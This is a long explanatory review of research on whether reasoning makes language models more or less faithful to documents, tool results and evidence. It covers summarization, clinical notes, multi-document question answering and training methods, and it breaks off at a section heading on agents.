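*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) on 100 documents from each of eight collections, which included news stories, scientific papers, novels and tables. It measured faithfulness with two automatic scores. SummaC estimates whether each sentence of a summary follows from the document, and AlignScore measures how well the information in the two texts matches.

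GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, had the highest average on both scores. People who rated summaries from five of the systems also found GPT-5's the most faithful, at 4.42 out of 5. The other four systems in that comparison all used GPT-4.1, so the result may reflect a better model rather than the benefit of reasoning.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high as it summarized how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. Both faithfulness scores fell as effort rose, and AlignScore fell more steeply. The summaries' similarity to human-written ones hardly changed, so the extra reasoning brought no visible benefit. Yuan and Zhang describe this as "over-thinking", in which the model elaborates on the source instead of compressing it.

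Across the systems in the study, summaries that reworded the source more also got lower SummaC scores. So if GPT-5 paraphrases more at higher effort, its scores could fall without any new false statements. The human ratings don't resolve this because they compare different systems, not different levels of effort.

The pattern also didn't hold consistently in a second model. Yuan and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens. On all three collections, AlignScore was highest at 256 tokens. Going from no thinking to the largest budget raised it on news stories (from 0.49 to 0.53), lowered it on scientific papers (from 0.88 to 0.75) and left it almost unchanged on tables. On the scientific papers, the largest of the three budgets produced the worst AlignScore but the best SummaC score.

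In a much larger set of summaries, however, GPT-5 was more faithful when it reasoned more. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how often their summaries of short articles contain unsupported statements. In the August 2025 version, GPT-5's rate was 4.9% at minimal reasoning effort and 1.4% at high effort. Over 831 articles, that is roughly 41 faulty summaries compared with 12, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The high-effort summaries were also longer, averaging 96 words compared with 84, so GPT-5 didn't become more faithful by saying less.

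Other models on the same leaderboard improved less or not at all. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at its default setting and 5.1% at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 4.4% without thinking and 4.5% with it, a difference of about one summary.

Differences between the two studies of GPT-5 could explain their opposite results. Vectara used mostly news articles, while Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on other kinds of text. Vectara's prompt also told models to stick to the passage, and a model that reasons for longer may follow that instruction more carefully. Finally, the studies used different automatic judges, which alone can reverse a result.

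### The same summaries under different judges

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and Vectara compared it with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports the results, along with a similar comparison between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Vectara had two kinds of judge mark the same summaries. One was HHEM, its own model for detecting hallucinations, which gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A summary with a score below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The other followed FACTS, a method from Google that averages the verdicts of several general-purpose language models. These are the hallucination rates:

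| Judge | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99% | 4.37% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99% | 3.09% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69% | 3.89% | 1.89% | 1.39% |

All four judges scored R1 as less faithful than V3, but R1's rate of unfaithful answers was 3.7 times V3's according to HHEM and about 1.5 times according to the others. For OpenAI's models, HHEM scored o1 as less faithful than GPT-4o, while the three pairs of language models scored it as more faithful. A preference for OpenAI's style can't explain the pairs' scores, since the pair made up of Claude and Gemini agreed with the two that included GPT-4o.

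The most likely explanation is that o1 and GPT-4o barely differed, with average HHEM scores of 0.89 and 0.90. With about a thousand articles, each gap between them in the table comes from fewer than ten summaries, so a few borderline cases can decide which model looks better. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

The result for R1 is more reliable, but R1 and V3 also differ in their training. The gap had also disappeared by the August 2025 leaderboard, where the updated R1-0528 had a rate of 7.7% and the updated V3-0324 had a rate of 8.0%. R1's rate had roughly halved since the first version, while V3's had doubled.

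Researchers at Vectara have since developed a new judge, FaithJudge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the limitations of existing detectors and explains the new method. The judging model sees other models' responses, with the hallucinations that people marked in them, before it assesses a new response. FaithJudge also counts a response as hallucinated if the response isn't a meaningful summary, so the definition of hallucination has changed too.

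Vectara's newer leaderboard can't isolate the effect of reasoning on summaries, because the models it ranks also differ in size, training and style. People have still sometimes used it as evidence that reasoning harms summaries. Vectara points out that several prominent reasoning models did badly when the leaderboard launched. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had 3.3%. The leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts. These are longer and harder than the articles on the old leaderboard, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 1.4% there.

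### Clinical notes and exact instructions

A doctor's consultation notes need to be more precise than a news summary because an invented symptom or drug could hurt someone. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models turn conversations between patients and clinicians into SOAP notes, which have sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes (objective), the assessment and the plan. The prompt told the models to use only what was stated in the conversation and to write "No information provided" where it contained nothing relevant.

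Faisal switched reasoning on and off with each provider's own setting. The next table shows the effect. The similarity column averages seven measures of how closely a note resembles the reference note, and the other two columns give two judging models' scores from 1 to 5.

| Model | Similarity, off → on | GPT-5.4 mini as judge, off → on | Gemma-4-E4B as judge, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
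| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the best notes without reasoning and the worst with it. Reasoning made little difference for the other two models, and one judge preferred their notes with reasoning on. The judges and the similarity measures agree about GPT-5.4, unlike in Vectara's test of o1.

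The size of GPT-5.4's drop depends on how the scores are averaged. The conversations come from three collections of 250, 66 and 10, and Faisal weights the collections equally so that the largest, which is synthetic, doesn't dominate. Ten conversations therefore determine a third of the score, and GPT-5.4 did worst on those ten, falling from 4.1 to 2.5 with GPT-5.4 mini as judge. If every conversation counts equally, the drops are about 0.4 and 0.5 points instead of 0.8 and 1.1, which is still much larger than any change in the other models.

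It is less clear that GPT-5.4 invented more with reasoning on. The judges' scores penalize both unsupported claims and missing facts, so a note that leaves out half the conversation also scores badly. Scores on the similarity measures that reward covering the reference note's content fell steeply, which fits omission at least as well as invention. The confidence interval around GPT-5.4's similarity score was about four times as wide with reasoning on, which suggests that a minority of notes were very poor rather than that all of them got slightly worse.

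Faisal also tested retrieval, separately from reasoning, by adding one earlier conversation and its finished note as a style example. The example contains no evidence about the patient, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning interacts with retrieved facts. Adding it did reduce GPT-5.4's loss from reasoning, from 0.82 to 0.49 points with one judge and from 1.08 to 0.66 with the other. Part of the loss may therefore have been due to the notes' style.

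The finding has some support from older models. Faisal cites a study by Jiageng Wu and colleagues (2025) that tested 95 language models on 87 tasks with clinical text. Prompting for a chain of thought lowered the performance of 86.3% of the models.

If form is part of the problem, the problem should also appear in tasks without a document. Senthil Kumar (2026) tested this in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly 100 words. Five Qwen3 models answered each prompt with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every rule fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse, so the small average drop is the net result of larger effects in both directions.

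Senthil Kumar sorted the rules by these effects. Thinking improved results by 5.3 points on rules that require planning, such as keeping count or coordinating parts of the answer, and worsened them by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where a single stray punctuation mark means failure. Because the sorting used the Qwen3 results, Qwen3 was bound to show a contrast. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent were a fairer test, since their results hadn't influenced the sorting. With thinking on, they gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning rules and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on exact form.

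Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from longer final answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the harm. The length of the reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because longer reasoning was associated with slightly better compliance with these rules (correlation 0.18).

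### Questions that draw on several documents

Reasoning helps more clearly when no single passage contains the answer. For example, to say whether two films belong to the same genre, a model may have to find each film in a different article and compare them. *LiR3AG* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four sets of such questions. The tests used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

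The models also answered the questions without any passages. This control is useful because thinking might improve what a model remembers rather than how it uses the text. The table shows averages over the three models, calculated from the paper's results. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Question set | With passages, thinking off → on | Without passages, thinking off → on |
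|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 51.0 → 61.4 | 35.2 → 40.7 |
| MuSiQue | 27.7 → 38.0 | 10.5 → 16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 43.2 → 46.8 | 24.6 → 32.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 63.9 → 62.7 | 55.2 → 57.4 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, thinking added about 10 points when the models were given passages and about 6 when they weren't. The larger gain with passages suggests that thinking helped the models combine what they had read. On HotpotQA, thinking added twice as much without passages as with them, so better recall from memory could explain the whole improvement. These figures are averages, and the models differed. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more from thinking without passages than with them on all four question sets.

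MultiHop-RAG is the exception, with a loss of about one point. Chen and colleagues suggest that its passages already suit multi-step questions so well that further reasoning leads the model away from a direct answer. They didn't test this, and such a small difference needs little explanation.

The benefit of thinking may come mostly from putting the evidence in order. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out the relevant passages and arrange them as numbered steps. Given these steps, the smallest Qwen3 model with thinking off beat the largest with thinking on in all four sets, for instance by 46.4 to 41.0 on MuSiQue. But GPT-4o-mini's own abilities contributed to this result. When the 8-billion-parameter model arranged the passages itself, it scored 34.4 on MuSiQue, less than the 37.9 it scored by thinking.

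Tests on conversations show a similar divide between what a text states and what must be inferred. *PerSo* (2026) asks models about the people in a dialogue. On one kind of question, thinking raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-3.5 model tested from 41.0% to 48.8%. On questions about a speaker's beliefs, which the text tends to state more openly, thinking lowered the accuracy of all three model sizes by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Each of these drops could be chance, though all three were in the same direction. The middle-sized model's accuracy fell further, from 73.8% to 66.5%, on identifying a speaker's intent. In long conversations, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that thinking generally helped models remember and locate earlier information but made almost no difference to "action suppression", a separate skill in that benchmark.

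### Answering from the text or from memory

To find out how reasoning models use retrieved passages, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3 answer 500 HotpotQA questions and GPT-4o-mini classify the chains of thought. They distinguish two strategies:

- In context-grounded reasoning, the model treats the passages as reliable and works out the answer from them. Asked about two films, for example, it reads that each is a documentary and concludes that they have this in common.
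- In knowledge-reconciled reasoning, the model compares the passages with what it learned in training and uses that knowledge to fill gaps or settle conflicts. The chain may remark that a passage "doesn't mention" something and then supply it from memory.

GPT-4o-mini placed 58.8% of the chains in the first group and 39.0% in the second, and labeled the rest ambiguous. The second strategy, turning to memory, usually appeared when the search had returned irrelevant passages. In those cases, it is a sensible response to missing evidence, not drift. It becomes a problem when the user wants answers based only on the documents, or when the model uses memory to override a correct passage.

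We also can't conclude from the 39% that reasoning makes models rely on memory, because a model with thinking off may do so just as often but leaves no chain to classify. A chain that quotes a passage might still end in an answer from memory. Testing models with altered passages would distinguish answers drawn from the passage from those drawn from memory.

There is good evidence that reasoning helps models recall what they know, which makes the second strategy more attractive. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) asked models for single facts without supplying any document. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. The strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with thinking. Better recall helps when the documents answer a question badly, but it also gives the model more material to add by mistake to a summary that should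 contain only what the documents say.

The risk is greatest when neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer, and the right response is to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models on this with thinking on and off. With retrieved documents, thinking raised average accuracy on answerable questions by 3.4 points. On unanswerable questions, thinking made six Qwen3 models more likely to decline correctly, by 11.6 points on average, and the other seven models less likely to, by the same amount, so the average across all 13 barely changed.

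Without documents, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. One reason is that thinking turned 372 abstentions into claims that the question rested on a false premise, while only 51 changed in the opposite direction. With retrieved documents, 315 abstentions became such claims and 133 changed in the opposite direction. Saying that something doesn't exist is a stronger claim than saying that one can't find it, and a lack of any mention in the documents doesn't support the stronger claim. Some models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, improved because thinking also led them to abstain where they had previously guessed.

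### Citations in longer conversations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that reasoning can reduce hallucination. They asked models difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, followed each with two more questions, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then searched for each cited source and read it, in full where necessary. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support what the model wrote. For programming, the judge looked instead for invented packages and functions.

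On the legal questions, they varied the reasoning effort:

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

A far smaller share of GPT-5.2's claims were unsupported with reasoning than without it. Most of the improvement came from moving from no reasoning to low effort, and medium effort did worse than low. The model also cited more sources with more effort, 920 different ones at high effort compared with 647 without reasoning. A longer answer with a lower rate can still contain as many unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed about the same at every effort level, while the number of sources it cited grew by nearly half.

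The benefit also varied by subject. With its default amount of thinking, GPT-5.2 improved on law, research and programming but got slightly worse on medical guidelines, from 72.7% to 74.0%. The older GPT-5 improved on all four subjects.

The models had no web search in these comparisons, so they had to remember the sources they cited. The lower rates could come from better recall, as in the single-fact questions, and don't show that reasoning keeps a model closer to a document in front of it. With web search on, GPT-5.2 with thinking cited a wrong or non-existent source for only 6.4% of its claims on the research questions, but the source didn't support the content of 51.6% of them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues note that the models often couldn't open the PDF files they found, so they may have guessed at the contents.

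*HalluWorld* (2026) comes closer to isolating a model's use of known facts, because it checks statements about a small grid world against that world's true state. On its hardest settings, thinking lowered the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With thinking, both models got worse on some settings and better on others.

In HalluHard, reasoning did not reduce DeepSeek-V3.2's hallucination rate. The average was 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it, and the rate on programming rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. Fan, Delsad and colleagues conclude that only "effective" thinking reduces hallucination, but this is hard to test without a way to tell in advance which models think effectively. Still, the contrast with GPT-5.2 suggests that the benefit depends on how a model was trained to use its reasoning.

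## Does training for reasoning teach models to answer from memory?

Whether reasoning helps a model stick to the evidence seems to depend partly on how the model learned to reason. Training usually pairs each question with one document or image and one right answer. If the model can already produce that answer from memory, it can be correct whether or not it uses the evidence, and training does not distinguish between the two.

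Suppose a question asks how a new technique affects a model's calibration, and the accompanying paper says that the technique improves it. Most papers report improvements, so a model could answer correctly without reading this one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, prove this in general. For any model that answers by reading, there is a rule that uses only the question and gives the same outputs on the whole training set. The model's and the rule's answers differ only when the document changes. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a set of 99,094 training examples in which the text contradicts what models are likely to know, is based on the same argument.

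The proof shows that this kind of training can't rule out the shortcut, but not that models take it.

### Better answers, weaker use of the document

Xu and colleagues looked for the shortcut in on-policy distillation, a way of training a small "student" model with a larger "teacher". In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response. At each token, the teacher reads the same question and document, plus the student's text so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

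loss at one position = sum of *p* × log(*p* / *r*) over all possible next tokens

Here *p* is the student's probability for a token and *r* is the teacher's. The loss is zero when the two match and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The test used QASPER, a collection of questions about research papers on language processing. For each question, the researchers changed the fact in the paper that determined the answer, for example from 4.2 points to 2.4. They updated every mention that depended on it and left the rest of the paper alone. Automatic checks and human reviewers confirmed that each edited test paper supported only the new answer. The student answered each version from scratch, so if it repeated an answer, textual inertia from its first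 response can't be the reason.

Xu and colleagues use the term "evidence bypass" for cases where a model answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer to the edited one. These are the results for different kinds of training:

| Training | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Old answer kept | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
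| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's reasoning traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

On-policy distillation made the student better on the original papers and worse on the edited ones. The "old answer kept" column counts only questions that the model first got right, which are a different set for each model. Out of all questions, the student answered correctly on the original paper and then kept that answer on the edited one for about 10% before distillation and 19% afterwards. That increase is larger than the fall in accuracy on edited papers, so the student must previously have given a different wrong answer to some of these questions.

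A general decline in reading ability wouldn't produce this pattern. When the researchers only paraphrased the key passage, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the original papers. When they deleted the passage, the rate at which the student correctly declined to answer fell from 22.0% to 14.4%. On PeerQA, a smaller collection of questions from peer reviews, distillation again raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on original papers, by 2.1 points, and lowered it on edited ones, by 2.6 points.

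Training on correct answers alone raised the share of old answers by 3.6 points, while training on the teacher's reasoning traces raised it by 9.5 points. This fits the idea that learning to reason weakens the use of evidence more than learning answers does. One reason might be that the researchers kept any trace with a correct final answer, even if its reasoning hadn't relied on the paper. But the traces also exposed the student to the teacher's habits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

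The best evidence that the old answers come from the student's prior is that distillation increased bypass most where the prior was strongest. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favored each original answer without seeing the paper, then divided the questions into quarters by that measure. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. This could happen even if the student hasn't memorized the paper, because it may just have a general tendency to favor answers in which new methods improve things.

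The teacher also affects the results. When the researchers marked the decisive passage for the teacher but not for the student, accuracy rose to 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%, below the level of the untrained model. Each question still came with only one paper, so training on one document per question allows the shortcut but doesn't make it inevitable. Some of the harm probably comes from a teacher that doesn't reliably find the evidence.

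The student models had only 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and wrote at most 768 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write. These results don't show how distillation affects large models or long chains of reasoning.

### Training on two versions of the same paper

If reading and recalling look the same in training, the remedy is to use examples that distinguish them. Xu and colleagues trained the student model on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the paper gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time.

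They also added a term to the loss that compares the two answers directly. Let *s* be the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer after reading one of the papers. For each paper, the extra loss is

max(0, 0.20 − *s*(answer this paper supports) + *s*(answer the other paper supports))

This reaches zero only when the supported answer leads by at least 0.20. The lead has to reverse when the paper changes, so a model that always prefers the same answer can't satisfy both halves of the pair.

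Ordinary distillation lowered scores on edited papers by 5.3 points and raised them on the originals by 3.4. Paired training recovered 3.5 of the points lost and kept 2.9 of the points gained. Across two collections and two student model sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss and kept 80% to 85% of the gain.

The recovery supports the diagnosis because pairing removes the ambiguity in the training data. Ordinary distillation received two unrelated papers for every pair, so extra training doesn't explain the recovery. Bypass also fell most in the quarter of questions with the strongest prior, from 49% to 35%, compared with a drop from 17% to 14% in the quarter with the weakest.

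However, exposure to edited papers wasn't enough. Without the extra loss term, the student gave the old answer less often (bypass fell to 27.2%), but its accuracy on edited papers was 38.5%, slightly lower than with ordinary distillation. Most of the recovery in accuracy came from directly training the student's preference between the two answers. Training on correct answers alone, with paired papers and no teacher, did nearly as well on edited papers (42.0%).

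The test papers were new to the student, but the researchers had edited them in the same way as the training papers, so the benefit may be smaller when documents conflict with a model's expectations in other ways. Even after training on pairs, the student used edited papers less well than it had before any training. *DeFacto* (2025) applies a similar idea to images, using altered versions for which the right response is "Unknown", and reports a closer link between evidence and answers.

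### When only the answer earns a reward

Reinforcement learning has no teacher to imitate. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question and a program marks the final answers. Each response then gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer taken from the document gets the same reward as a correct guess.

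In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people checked 437 reasoning chains step by step against the supplied text. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. That share may differ in ordinary chains, because the researchers chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed. Still, rewarding answers alone would clearly reinforce some unsupported reasoning.

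Pham and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO. Rewarding only answers improved accuracy at every size but had mixed effects on grounding. As scored by one of two judging models, the share of supported steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, barely changed in the 4-billion one (77.3% to 77.7%) and fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in the 8-billion one. When they also rewarded supported steps, the shares rose to 74.6%, 78.7% and 79.1%, and accuracy improved further.

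A more drastic experiment removes the evidence from training altogether. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems. They replaced every diagram with a blank image or a random one, or deleted the conditions and question from the text. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematical problems, with the images and text intact:

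| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Complete problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training on blank images produced about half the normal gain in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. Models can improve this way because they sometimes reach the right answer without the diagram, and GRPO could reinforce those responses. Before training, the larger model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images. The slight lead for random images is probably noise. The smaller model did better with real images than with blank ones on all three training sets the researchers tried.

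Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen reasoning that the language model already has. The gains from normal training support this conclusion. On MathVerse, a benchmark that varies how much information the text provides, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points on problems with the most informative text and only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the others. The conclusion could also help explain why reasoning models fall behind their base models on perception tests.

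But these models had not learned to ignore images. When the researchers used blank images at test time, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 21.7 points without reinforcement learning, 22.8 points after normal training and 21.6 points after training on blank images. The experiment shows that the reward can teach useful reasoning without teaching a model to examine images, which is different from teaching it to answer from memory.

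### False captions and false starts

Reinforcement learning might also change how easily text misleads a model about an image. In a workshop paper, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about counting and spatial relations. They added a false caption to the prompt or began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image. Either change substantially lowered the accuracy of five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The false caption tests the effect of misleading material in the prompt and the false start tests textual inertia, so neither tests whether models answer from memory.

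To see what training contributes, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves and tested it at intervals. Accuracy with false captions and false starts rose during training, so reinforcement learning didn't simply make the model easier to mislead, but false captions still lowered accuracy markedly. In another run, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with an added caption or opening statement, half of them true and half false. That model did almost as well with false captions as with none, but it improved less on false starts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models learn to continue whatever reasoning they find in their chain, but can more easily disregard a caption. They also warn that random variation between training runs sometimes outweighed the effect of the training data.

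As training went on, the models' final answers matched their reasoning less often. Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness, but when a model reasons wrongly and then answers correctly, the answer may be better grounded than the reasoning. Consistent with this, the models that best resisted misleading text were also the ones whose answers and reasoning disagreed most often. Mismatches also appeared when nothing in the prompt was false, though, so resistance to misleading text doesn't explain all of them.

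Rewarding consistency caused a different problem. The researchers kept the added captions and openings, and gave credit only for correct answers that matched the reasoning. The model learned to follow the true captions and openings but did not learn to reject the false ones.

Commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were more consistent. But the researchers could only tell these models to start from a false statement and couldn't write one directly into their reasoning, so the two false-start tests aren't quite the same.

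One comparison in this study helps separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out reasoning. On a small set of multi-step spatial questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.2%, while SpaceR and Vision-R1, two reasoning models built on it, each scored 54.4%. The researchers then inserted a short, uninformative reasoning passage so that the models would answer at once. SpaceR's score rose to 60.5%, but Vision-R1's stayed at 54.4%. On these questions, writing out the reasoning seems to cause most of SpaceR's loss. Vision-R1's loss probably comes from training, since it remains even without the written reasoning.

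### When familiarity helps and when it misleads

Prior knowledge can also help a model reason about a document. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built 1,200 questions on Wikipedia introductions to well-known subjects such as the Apollo program. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the logic of each passage. On reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, all nine models tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the invented details.

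The models rarely failed by recalling the real answer, which appeared in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions. Familiar subjects apparently make a passage easier to work with, perhaps because a model can better tell known people and events apart.

Models gave the old answer much more often in the study by Xu and colleagues than in MemoReason, possibly because the documents were edited differently. Xu and colleagues changed one fact and left the rest of the paper intact, so everything around that fact still pointed to the original answer. MemoReason leaves little in the text to prompt the model's memory. Tighidet and colleagues also tested partial replacement, and accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose towards half, then partly recovered when they replaced everything. Familiarity seems to mislead models most when a document mixes known facts with changed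 ones.

The effect of conflicting evidence also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed or conflicted with what they had learned in training. Conflict did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with one that agreed. A passage can also override memory when the model is told to rely on its own knowledge. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible conflicting one and 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one.

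Models are less likely to follow a document after they have stated their own answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed models one sentence that contradicted a fact they might know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when the sentence came with the question, but 85.1% when the model had already answered from memory. GPT-5.5 fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. After answering, Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of well-known ones.

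This setup combines a prior with textual inertia. A reasoning chain that starts by recalling an answer might have the same effect, but Jeripity Venkata tested only conversations.

Training for reasoning could also make models depend more on familiar subjects. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary Instruct model and a Think model trained to write a chain of thought. On reasoning questions, the Think model scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct model when passages contained real details and 12.6 points higher when the details were invented, so its gap between real and invented passages was 2.4 points wider.

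Memory probably isn't the reason for the wider gap. On questions whose answers changed with the details, the gap was almost the same in the two versions (8.1 and 7.8 points). The versions differed mainly on questions whose answers weren't in the passage. With invented details, the Think version did 5.5 points worse on these questions and the Instruct version did 4.2 points better. Filling in missing answers from memory should have lowered scores more with real subjects than with invented ones.

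Like most of the comparisons above, this one varies a model's training, not how long it reasons. Tighidet and colleagues did vary reasoning effort in one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The gap between real and invented passages was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high effort, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

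## Do agents ignore what their tools return?

A document or image is usually in the context before a model starts to reason. An agent also receives new evidence while it works. It is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to search the web, run code or crop an image (which some researchers use to make a model look again). The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as running a test.
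2. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context.
3. The agent reads the result, reasons again, and either requests another action or gives its answer.

Agents often write down what they expect to find before a tool returns its result. The result can then contradict the agent's own text. In VisualSwap, researchers created this kind of conflict by swapping in a second image, but with agents it can arise without any intervention.

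### Thinking instead of acting

An agent can also fail to ask for a tool's result. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback. An overthinking agent might plan many steps ahead and take none of them, send several actions at once without waiting for results, or stop because it predicts its fix will work.

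In one study, 19 models attempted real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt, without being told whether it had succeeded, and scored it from 0 (appropriate use of feedback) to 10 (complete detachment from it). Four experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The paper gives the total number of records as 4,018 in some places and 3,908 in others.

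Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems, but this is only a correlation. A model that doesn't understand the code may both overthink and fail for that reason. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, which would make overthinking partly a result of failure. The score also counts giving up early, which by itself makes failure likely.

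Comparing attempts by the same model avoids some of these problems. The researchers took two attempts by OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort and kept the one with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, so the score helps predict which of a model's attempts will work. Overthinking could still be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model may plan more or give up when an attempt is going badly.

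A model can reason for longer without overthinking more in this sense. At high effort, o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score than at low effort (2.43 compared with 2.77) and solved more problems (29.1%). Letting o1 call tools through a built-in format made a bigger difference, lowering its score to 1.05 and raising its success rate to 47.7%. Some of what looked like a preference for internal reasoning may have been trouble calling tools without that format.

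### Ignoring a correct result

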